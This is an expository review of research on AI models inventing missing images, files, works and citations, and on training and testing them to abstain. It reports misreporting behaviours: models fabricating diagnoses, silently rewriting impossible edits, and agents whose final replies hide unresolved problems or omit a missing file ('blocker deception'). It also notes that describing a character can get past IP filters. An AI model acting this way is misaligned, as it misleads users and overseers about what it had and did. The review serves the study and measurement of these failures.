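A model can score well in training by responding to a phrase that usually appears when content is missing, without checking whether the content is missing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

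An instruction unrelated to confidence can also stop a model from abstaining. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer quiz questions only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%. People often write instructions like this. A user who asks for "just something quick for the fridge" could lead a model trained to abstain to invent the album sleeve.

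The trained model didn't apply the thresholds consistently either. Moon had trained it on only two, 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model answered fewer questions than at 50%, when it should have answered more. A later version trained on four thresholds mostly corrected this, but the same request for a short reply still made it answer 93% of questions.

Training on one kind of gap may also fail to carry over to another. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose by 58.7 percentage points on questions drawn largely from the same sources as its training data, but by only about 10 on each of two unfamiliar sets. The original model already abstained on 82.3% of one of those sets, which left less room for improvement. Zhai and colleagues also excluded requests whose meaning was unclear, so the model was not trained to handle a title shared by several albums. Such cases seem particularly hard.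 In the robot tests, six leading models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects.

The training method also affects the result. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied several methods to three small models that read images. With two of the methods, refusal rates rose to between 84% and 95% on questions that couldn't be answered from the image. Another method reached 89% with one model but only 31% with a second. Even when refusal rates were high, some replies mixed a refusal with other kinds of response. A simple test might count "I can't see the sleeve, but it shows a pier" as an abstention, but the user would still be told about a pier that the model invented.

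### Building a training set for missing works

These failures suggest that developers should vary the available content while keeping the request the same. For "make a poster in the style of this album, Salt Harbour", one version could include the album's sleeve, another a different record's sleeve, and a third no attachment. In other versions, a search could return results for two albums with that title, or no results. Since the wording never changes, the model can't use it to tell which version it has. Every version should also include requests for short replies, strict formats and casual language, so that the model doesn't learn to guess when it sees them.

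The reward for each version should depend on what the system could access. A model that can't find the cassette should earn credit for reporting that, even though the cassette exists, and lose credit for claiming that the cassette doesn't exist. If the right sleeve is attached, a model that replies that it found nothing should lose credit in proportion to how much the reply would inconvenience the user. A clarifying question should earn credit only when the user's answer would help, as in the training on simulated later turns.

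Developers should leave at least one kind of gap out of training and use it to test the model. For example, they could train a model on failed uploads and dead links but not on shared titles, then ask it about the album Salt Harbour when three albums have that name. Its response would be good evidence of whether it has learned to check what it has or only to recognise an empty attachment.

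## Getting image and video generators to decline

When a user requests a poster for an album that a language model can't find, the model may have learned to write "I couldn't find this album". A product built around that model may still show an invented poster below the sentence, because many image generators return a picture for every prompt. To decline the request, the system has to tell the user it couldn't find the album and also stop the image from being generated.

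The most direct study of this problem is *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, which tested models that both read and generate pictures. It counts a response as abstention only if the text states that the request is impossible and the model outputs no picture. Returning the user's picture unchanged doesn't count, because the model has still output a picture.

### Possible and impossible edits

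The study's benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, has 1,050 pairs of requests, each with one possible and one impossible edit. An edit is impossible if no picture could meet all the requirements. For example, one picture shows a car with no rear spoiler. A model asked to coat the spoiler would first have to add one, which would break the rule against changing the rest of the picture.

The pairs are divided equally among seven categories. In six of them, such as changing a material or moving an object, both requests in a pair use the same picture. In the seventh, mazes, both requests use the same instruction, and the pictures differ only in a single cell that blocks the only path in one of the mazes.

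The team measured two things:

- editing success, the share of possible edits that the model completes without changing anything else;
- refusal success, the share of impossible edits for which the model states that the edit is impossible and draws nothing.

A model scores 0 on refusal if it always produces a picture and 0 on editing if it always declines. Some models could not avoid producing a picture, so the team credited a refusal in the text even if a picture followed.

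Even with this generous rule, the eight models almost never refused. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones. It solved about half of the solvable mazes and refused none of the unsolvable ones. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, from ThinkMorph, which completed only 8.0% of possible edits. An AI judge scored the responses. In samples of 200 responses, it agreed with the majority of three people on 98.5% of refusals and 97.0% of edits.

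### The third pond

One request asks the model to dry out "the third pond from the left" in a picture that has only one pond. The team read the reasoning that five of the models wrote for every impossible request, and sorted it into four groups:

- Refusal: the model concludes that there is no third pond and plans no edit.
- Acknowledging, then complying: the model notes that the third pond is missing and plans an edit anyway, often by adding ponds.
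- Premise acceptance: the model plans the edit as if there were three ponds.
- Premise rewriting: the model dries the only pond and presents this as what the user asked for.

Every model accepted or rewrote the request in at least 96.8% of its responses. BAGEL and Uni-CoT did not check the instruction against the picture in more than half of their responses. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described the picture, but in about half of their responses they described things that weren't in it. SenseNova-U1.0 mostly rewrote the request. In 48.1% of its responses, it dropped the part it couldn't meet and edited an object that did exist.

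These failures probably need different remedies. A model that skips the picture might improve if it had to list the objects first, but that won't help a model that lists three ponds when there is one. Rewriting can be hard for the user to notice. Someone who asks for a larger lighthouse on the Salt Harbour sleeve and gets a larger pier may conclude that they misremembered the cover.

Rewriting can also be a sensible guess, since a person with one pond in their picture probably means that pond. The model's mistake is not mentioning the change. "There is only one pond, so I dried that one" would suit many users better than a bare refusal, but it doesn't count as abstention under the study's strict definition because the model still produces a picture.

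### Reminders and a separate reader

The team then added a sentence to every request, asking the model to report if no solution existed and briefly explain why. The table shows percentages for five of the eight models.

| Model | Impossible edits refused, no reminder | Impossible edits refused, with reminder | Possible edits refused, with reminder | Possible edits completed, without and with reminder |
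|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkMorph | 1.7 | 57.5 | 35.6 | 8.0, 5.2 |
| BAGEL | 0.0 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 36.8, 34.7 |
| Uni-CoT | 0.0 | 40.4 | 25.0 | 42.1, 39.7 |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 0.0 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 9.8, 2.9 |
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 68.4, 68.3 |

The reminder made models refuse more without making them much better at telling impossible edits from possible ones. BAGEL-Canvas even refused possible edits more often than impossible ones. If 5 in every 100 requests were impossible, BAGEL would correctly refuse about 3 of them and wrongly refuse about 27 of the other 95. A similar instruction worked far better in Mohammadi's pilot with text.

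The team also tried putting a separate vision-language model, which reads pictures and text, in front of the generator to rewrite each request as an instruction for an image editor. Without the reminder, one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 53.9% of the impossible edits in its reasoning. But it had no way to stop the process, so the editor drew a picture each time.

With the reminder, the vision-language model could also skip the editor by writing a marker. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, then refused 83.6% of impossible edits, but it also refused 27.8% of possible ones, and editing success fell from 67.1% to 48.9%. Developers should give the front model a way to reply without calling the generator, but these results suggest the model also needs training in when to use it. The study tested only open models, so commercial systems may do better.

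### VisTA: training on pairs

The team's own method, VisTA, trains a single model to judge whether an edit is possible before generating a picture. The training set has 38,224 pairs like those in the benchmark. When an edit is possible, the target response is a written plan followed by the finished picture. Otherwise, it is an explanation of what in the request can't be met, followed by a marker that ends the response without a picture.

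The training process adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its responses are from the targets:

L = (1/N_text) Σ ℓ_text + λ (1/N_image) Σ F ℓ_image

The sums run over the examples in a batch. ℓ_text and ℓ_image are the errors in the text and the picture, N_text and N_image are the numbers of pieces of text and picture in the batch, and λ, the weight of the picture error, is 1. F is 1 for a possible edit and 0 for an impossible one, so the model still learns from impossible examples what to write and when to stop, but they add nothing to the picture error.

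Applied to UniREdit-BAGEL, this produced a model that refused 93.0% of impossible edits without a reminder and only 0.8% of possible ones. It completed 74.3% of possible edits, up from 68.4%. If 5 in 100 requests were impossible, it would correctly refuse nearly all 5 and wrongly refuse about 1 of the other 95. It never generated an image after refusing.

Three further experiments help explain the result:

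- A model trained only on the possible edits completed 72.0% of them and refused 0.3% of impossible ones. The refusals therefore come from the impossible examples. The gap in editing is too small to show that those examples improve editing, but they don't seem to harm it.
- When generic refusals replaced the explanations, refusal success fell to 80.1% and editing success to 66.3%. On unsolvable mazes, refusal success fell from 96.0% to 41.3%.
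- A model that saw no mazes in training still refused 94.0% of the unsolvable ones. It solved only 48.0% of the solvable ones, compared with 88.0% for the full model.

The last experiment is encouraging, because Abstain-R1's training carried over much less well to unfamiliar questions. However, the team trained each model only once. In the six categories other than mazes, a model could also learn to tell impossible instructions from possible ones by their style, because two AI models wrote almost all of the impossible ones, in training and in the benchmark, while the possible ones came from an existing dataset. Mazes avoid this problem because possible and impossible mazes come with the same instruction. A test with the pictures removed would show how much style matters in the other categories.

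VisTA's results provide little evidence about how models handle requests for unknown works. A model can settle every request in Draw-or-Decline by examining the supplied picture and applying general knowledge. A poster in the style of the 1991 cassette is possible by the study's definition, because the sleeve exists and someone who owned it could draw a faithful poster. But the model doesn't know what the sleeve looks like, and VisTA's training doesn't teach a model to check for such gaps in its knowledge.

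Developers could probably extend the method to image and video generators by having the model draw each work several times, comparing the results with the real work, and training the model to decline requests for the works it gets wrong. They would pair each request with the same request plus a picture of the work. As with R-Tuning, they would have to redo the labels for every new generator.

### Refusing a character the model can draw

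An image system may also refuse because it recognises the subject. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and commercial logos. Some prompts named the subject, and others only described its appearance.

The three models the team ran on its own computers refused no prompts. Refusal rates among the 11 commercial models ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The three strictest refused about 80% of prompts that included a name, and most of the prompts they let through were for logos. Every model still produced recognisable protected subjects, in 14% to 49% of cases, though the AI detector used to measure this often made mistakes.

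The services gave almost no explanation for refusing. Most returned an error code that mentioned only content moderation. Google's Nano Banana had no such code and returned "unknown". Hoag and colleagues couldn't tell whether a service had blocked a name, flagged the whole prompt or rejected the finished picture. Someone using an app built on one of these services would presumably learn no more.

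As with text, the right next step depends on the reason:

| Why there is no picture | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't know the character | Send a picture of the character |
| The edit conflicts with the supplied picture | Change the request or send another picture |
| The service doesn't allow drawings of the character | Ask for an original character |
| The filter has made a mistake | Reword the request or report the error |
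| The service has failed | Try again later |

Sending a picture helps in the first case but can lead to a second refusal in the third. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks for policy breaches in the prompt, any pictures the user supplies and the finished image, but reports no test of unknown or missing works. Filters also make mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a harmless story about escaping from a mental hospital.

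A policy can also lead a system to rewrite requests without telling the user. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that the company trained the model's thinking mode to turn requests that break its rules into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of the pictures from this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. This is a reasonable safety measure, but if a system silently rewrote a request for a protected superhero, the user would get a generic superhero and couldn't tell whether the system didn't know the character or had avoided drawing it.

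A system can state the general reason for a refusal without revealing which check stopped the request. Someone refused a picture of Wonder Woman can probably guess the general reason anyway. Identifying the check could help people get round the filter, because users who learn that a name triggered the refusal can describe the character instead, and the 14 models refused only 7% to 8% of such descriptions on average.

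Developers can monitor this by sorting refusals by the reason given. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* separates refusals for missing evidence, refusals for safety, and generic refusals that give no clear reason. A high share of generic refusals would mean many users have to guess what to do. The scheme also counts a reply that mixes a refusal with an answer as an attempted answer, which is stricter than the generous rule in Draw-or-Decline.

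### What is known about video

No published test seems to measure whether video generators decline when a prompt refers to an unknown title or person, or to a reference clip they never received. The closest studies measure whether the video is correct and give no credit for declining.

*Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 150 prompts that depend on particular facts or appearances, such as two named characters from the game Honkai: Star Rail. The generators scored 8 to 20 out of 100 for matching the real subject's appearance, but 47 to 70 for visual quality. The appearance score of one generator, MiniMax-H3, stayed at 8 when a language model expanded the prompt without searching, but rose to 63 with a trained search agent. *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (Wang and Chen, 2026) found that even the strongest of nine generators often got the appearance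 of specific subjects wrong. Video generators evidently invent plausible details to fill gaps, much as image generators do.

The agents that operate these generators also have little room to decline. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGen-Agent*, instruct their agent not to give a final answer until it has generated a video, and the software makes it continue if it stops early. If a problem remains after the video is checked, the agent must submit its latest version and note the problem in its reasoning. Its final reply must state only that the video is finished, so a user who doesn't see the reasoning won't learn about the problem. Zeng and colleagues' agent must return a video prompt and a list of reference images. The list can be empty, but the output has no field for reporting that the agent couldn't find a person or place.

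Video generators also drop difficult parts of a request. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for a wave to flatten a sandcastle late in the clip. The generator returned a sandcastle on a beach, much like the video it made from a prompt that didn't mention the wave. This resembles premise rewriting, although the request was possible and the generator wrote no reasoning to explain the change.

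Existing benchmarks would rarely reveal a failure to decline:

- *CoinVE-200K* (2026) selects clips that are suitable for editing and removes those with ambiguous content.
- *InstructX* (2025) keeps only editing instructions that fit the source video.
- *BRITE* (2026) asks for implausible scenes, such as a feather falling faster than a bowling ball, and tests whether the generator follows the instruction.

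All three are reasonable ways to measure editing or instruction following, but none includes a request that the generator should decline because the prompt refers to something missing.

Some of the findings on images very likely apply to video. Like an image generator, a video generator turns a prompt into visual output and has no separate way to report that something is missing, so the model that calls it needs the option to reply without calling it. A program can count attached clips as easily as attached pictures. The rough drafts that Wang and colleagues use in ProactGen reveal some wrong guesses early, but a draft showing the wrong person won't alert someone who doesn't know what the right person looks like.

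It is less clear whether paired training would work as well for video. Developers could train the front model on the same request with and without the reference clip. But some gaps in video depend on what happens over time. If a user asks for slow motion at the moment the singer drops the microphone, the model has to process the whole clip to detect that this never happens. In tests by Pramono and colleagues, vision-language models were especially poor at detecting when the decisive moment in a video was hidden. VisTA's 93.0% is therefore a poor guide to the refusal rate similar training would achieve with video.

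## Testing whether a model invents missing images, files and works

Users usually can't tell from a polished reply whether the model had the image or album it describes, so testers withhold the content on purpose to know that it didn't. In published tests of this kind, the share of invented replies ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the prompt and what the grader counts as an invention.

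### Questions about images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues measured the mirage effect with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, birds and paintings. They sent each question without its image and didn't mention that it was missing. GPT-5 then graded the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%.

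The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" as the number on a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Contradictions like this would reveal the invention, but most users see only one model's answer.

Small changes to the prompt made the problem worse. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the team added a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which a developer might have expected to make a model check for evidence. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did through the developer interface, so the 60% figure is a better guide to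 software built on these models than to the chat apps. Adding the attachment line removed most of that difference.

The grading could err in either direction. It would count a reply as a mirage if the model answered from general knowledge without describing a picture, but it would not count "I'm not certain, but this looks like melanoma," even though the model had invented a finding.

In a separate experiment, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and told it that one image was attached, though none was. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease, but worried patients often ask in similar terms.

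### Right answers without the image

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six well-known image and video benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Models can answer some of these questions from general knowledge and others from clues in the wording.

Developers often look for questions a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On all three benchmarks where the team tried this, GPT-5.1 scored lower than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On a benchmark covering 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in 5. The team suggests that the model reasons differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. That is possible, but they tested one model with one wording, and the added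 instruction also asked it to explain its choice. It is more certain that asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

The team instead removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on one set of microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score understates how well the model could see the images. With five options per question, random guessing would score 20%, so the filter must have selected questions that these models tend to get wrong. The filter also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved.

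### Diagnoses based on age, sex and race

Other details in the prompt can change what a model invents. In *Hearsay*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a "skin mole" with no image attached. Most prompts gave the user's age, sex and race, and all stated that there was one attachment. The models had to reply by filling in a form, but they could leave the diagnosis empty.

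According to the university's own summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses overall. Vohra's detailed results imply rates of nearly half for GPT-5.4, about 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini. The comparison isn't quite even, because the form prevented Claude from using its reasoning mode, while the other two ran at a medium reasoning setting.

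GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis for about half of the prompts that included personal details, but for 11% of the X-ray prompts and 19% of the skin prompts that didn't. For 32-year-old Black users asking about a chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the model may have been reflecting real differences in risk rather than a prejudice in its training text. Vohra's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither would justify a diagnosis from an X-ray that the model never received.

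Claude's inventions depended on a single word in the prompt. It named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", but in none when Vohra changed this to "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 gave similar answers with either wording. Testing only "lesion" would have missed Claude's problem, while testing only "mole" would have made Claude seem much worse than it was on most other prompts.

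In 62 of those 94 responses, Claude's explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field contained melanoma. A person reading the explanation might class these replies as honest, while hospital software reading only the diagnosis field would record a cancer. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, and Claude answered yes all 100 times. Graders therefore need to read every part of the output that a person or program might use.

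### Comparing GPT-5's 9% with the higher rates

OpenAI's test of missing charts, described earlier, gave gpt-5-thinking a failure rate of only 9%. The three tests differ in several ways at once.

| | Asadi and colleagues | Vohra | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, including GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | gpt-5-thinking |
| Subject of the questions | 20 kinds of image | Three kinds of medical image | Charts |
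| Reasoning | Several settings | Medium | Reasoning model |
| What counts as a failure | No mention of the missing image and no uncertainty | A diagnosis in the form | A reply classed as deceptive |
| Failure rate | Above 60% on average | Nearly half | 9% |

Reasoning alone can't explain the low rate, because o3 also reasons before answering and failed 87% of the time on the same charts. o3's result also shows that the chart questions can prompt invented answers and that OpenAI's grading can detect them. The effects of the other differences are harder to separate, including gpt-5-thinking's training on missing inputs and OpenAI's definition of deception, which might exclude some confident answers that Asadi and colleagues would count.

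This would be fairly easy to narrow down. Someone could send the Phantom-0 questions and the chart questions to the same version of GPT-5, at the same reasoning setting, and grade all the replies by both definitions. Measuring the effect of the training would be harder because it would require an otherwise identical model that had never been trained on missing inputs.

Other work at least shows that training can have an effect this large. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a two-stage method that lowered mirage rates in all 15 training runs on ten models, from 45–88% before training to 3–18% afterwards. The trained models no longer invented anything for blank images. Their remaining errors occurred when they were given the wrong image from the right field, such as another patient's scan. They also sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

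A separate program can also catch many inventions without any change to the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank images. Its method uses a second model, trained to match pictures with text, to measure how closely the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. This cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. The program correctly sorted images into related, unrelated and blank 83.5% of the time, so it probably blocks some answers about related images.

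### Missing files and newer models

Newer models don't always do better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

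An agent can fail to report a problem without inventing anything. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five reviews of Salt Harbour, and one of the files won't open. The agent might summarise the other four accurately and never mention the fifth, and the user would assume that the summary covered all five. A grader who looked only for invented details would pass this reply, so a test that uses files should also check whether the agent accounts for every file it was supposed to use.

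It is unclear whether the 9% for missing charts still applies to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceptive interactions with users, but the two tests it lists cover coding tasks and a broken search tool, not missing images.

### Works that don't exist

Researchers can test whether a model invents works by making up a name and asking about it, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the basketball player Wilson Brown. The model must have invented any specific fact it gives about a nonexistent player, so nobody has to check the details. But the made-up name may belong to someone real, so the tester has to search for it first. And if the name looks stranger than most real ones, a model could pass by rejecting odd names and still invent details about an obscure cassette with an ordinary title.

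Researchers can also test for this tendency by asking a model for citations and checking whether the works exist. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the share of invented citations ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 language models. The share was 28% for publications from 2000 and 99% for those from 2025, many of which probably appeared too late for the models' training data. The models cited famous titles repeatedly, and their citations of less prominent works were more likely to be invented. When the models judged whether citations were valid, their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so asking a model to check its own references from memory is unlikely to help.

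Even models that can search the web cite some links that don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in answers from ten systems with web search. It counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report.

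Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini's agent produced nearly three quarters of the links in that group, so the evidence is mainly about that one product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary search models.

The method can also misjudge individual links. A real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as invented. A model may give an invented address for a real paper, which the user can still search for by title. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

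When three newer models could call a program to test each link before replying, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

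These figures don't show how much search itself reduces invention, because *GhostCite* and the study by Rao and colleagues used different models and questions, and counted different things. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the same model for the same references with search on and off, and check both the titles and the links.

### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in research papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three sites that host preprints, meaning papers posted before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team estimated that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They reached this number in four steps:

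1. They looked up each title in two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove items such as news articles and to correct titles that software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. A reference passed if Scholar listed the work itself or showed at least three mentions of it elsewhere.
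4. They compared the share that still had no match with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and treated the increase as invented references.

The last step matters most, because papers contained untraceable references long before chatbots. Some had misspelt titles, and others cited works that the databases didn't cover. The estimate for a given month is

N = R × ε

where R is the number of references that month and ε is the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022. By August 2025, ε had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. This method estimates a total without identifying which individual references are invented.

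Several choices probably make the estimate too low. The team excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title, and a real title with invented authors would count as a match. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a study of papers at leading conferences, uses a wider definition that also covers substantial errors in the list of authors. Neither definition covers a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, a problem Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

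The estimate would be too high if ordinary mismatches had also increased since 2022, for example because authors were citing more papers that the databases hadn't yet added. To check this, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the shares they judged to be invented were consistent with the team's estimates in all four. But with only 100 references per collection, the margin of error could be about ten percentage points either way.

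The figure of 146,932 is also more precise than the method allows. The data ended in August 2025, and the team projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. PubMed Central accounted for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 invented references estimated for August, and the team apparently scaled the 8,140 up from a 10% sample. "More than 100,000" would be a safer summary.

The audit counts only the invented references that authors left in their papers, so it doesn't measure how often models invent them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 20% to 91% of the references models produced were invented, far above the rates in papers. Authors presumably delete many of these, and most references in papers don't come from a chatbot. The audit does show that later checks miss many invented references. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, about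 85% of the invented references remained in the published version.

Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. An agent searching for such a title would find a record and might conclude that the work exists. A citation in another paper is therefore weak evidence that a work exists, and the agent should look for the work itself or the publisher's page.

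Court filings have the same problem. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court penalized a New York lawyer for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Known cases don't show how common the problem is, because they come to light only when a judge or an opponent checks the citations. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in legal documents than in science because there is less to check them against. This seems doubtful for case citations, which lawyers can look up in legal databases, but more plausible for descriptions of what a case decided.

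### A test with four kinds of prompt

Like the training set described earlier, a good test would keep the request the same and change only what the system can find. The testers could commission 100 albums that have never been online, each by an invented band, and give the system a search tool whose results they control. Each prompt would say "Make a poster in the style of", followed by an album title, such as Salt Harbour, and the band's name. The system would receive each prompt in four separate conversations, with different search results each time.

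| Kind of prompt | What the search tool returns | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Present | One album with that title, with a picture of its sleeve | A poster in the right style |
| Absent | An old concert listing that mentions the album, but no picture | A not-found reply that asks for a photo, or a labelled stand-in |
| Ambiguous | Two releases with that title and different sleeves | A question about which one the user means |
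| Nonexistent | The band's complete discography, which doesn't include the title | A reply that the discography doesn't list it, with a request to check the title |

"The band never released that" is a reasonable reply in the last row, because the system has the full discography, but it would be an error in the absent version.

The testers could run a similar test for uploaded files by attaching the correct record sleeve, a blank image, another record's sleeve or nothing. Another record's sleeve is worth including because trained models still make most of their mistakes on incorrect images from the same field as the correct one.

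The results should include separate scores for:

- **invention**, the share of absent, ambiguous and nonexistent prompts to which the system responds with an unlabelled poster, including one based on a silent choice between two releases;
- **useful questions**, the share of ambiguous prompts to which it responds by asking something that would settle which release the user means;
- **not-found replies**, the share of absent and nonexistent prompts for which it accurately reports what it couldn't find, with or without a labelled stand-in;
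- **false refusals**, the share of present prompts that it declines.

The test should also record how many posters are correct when the sleeve is available. As an invented example, suppose three systems take the test, with 100 prompts of each kind. The first replies "I couldn't find that album" to everything. The second always draws an unlabelled poster. The third usually responds well but makes mistakes of every kind. A simple combined score gives one point for a correct poster when the sleeve is available, and one point for anything other than an unlabelled poster in the other three cases.

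| | Always declines | Always draws | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, out of 400 | 300 (75%) | 95 (24%) | 285 (71%) |
| Correct posters, out of 100 | 0 | 95 | 90 |
| False refusals, out of 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Inventions, out of 300 | 0 | 300 | 105 |
| Useful questions, out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Not-found replies, out of 200 | 200 | 0 | 135 |

The system that always declines never makes a poster, but it has the highest combined score because three quarters of the prompts have something wrong with them. The separate scores show that it refuses all 100 requests it could have fulfilled and never asks a useful question.

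Weighting the results to match ordinary use doesn't solve this. Suppose 5 in every 100 real requests refer to missing or ambiguous content, divided equally among the three kinds. The system that always declines would then score 5 out of 100, which is about right. But the system that always draws would score 90, slightly ahead of the mixed system's 89, even though it invents something every time content is missing. Because missing content has so little weight, inventions barely affect the total, however much harm each one does.

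The score that Pramono and colleagues used for physics videos, which combines accuracy with the difference in abstention rates, avoids both problems. If testers count every response except an unlabelled poster as abstaining, both extreme systems score 0 and the mixed one scores about 0.55. This is a better single number, but "I couldn't find that album" still counts the same as a useful question when the search has found two albums. Testers could also count the albums for which a system responds well to all four versions. Both extreme systems would again get 0, but the mixed system could get anything from 0 to 55, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same albums, so testers would have to report this number separately.

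With 100 prompts of each kind, small rates are uncertain. Four false refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%. A system that invents nothing in 100 prompts could still have a true invention rate of about 3%. Repeating the same prompt shows how much one system's replies vary, but finding out how well the result applies to other works would require testing more albums.

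The testers should repeat the whole set with a few changes that had large effects in earlier studies. They could replace "style" with "artwork", ask for a short reply or a fixed format, add an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and change the reasoning setting. For uploads, one version should include a false note that a file is attached, to imitate a product that counts the file and then loses it. Another should state accurately that no file arrived. Comparing the two versions would show how many inventions a developer could prevent just by giving the model a correct list of its inputs.
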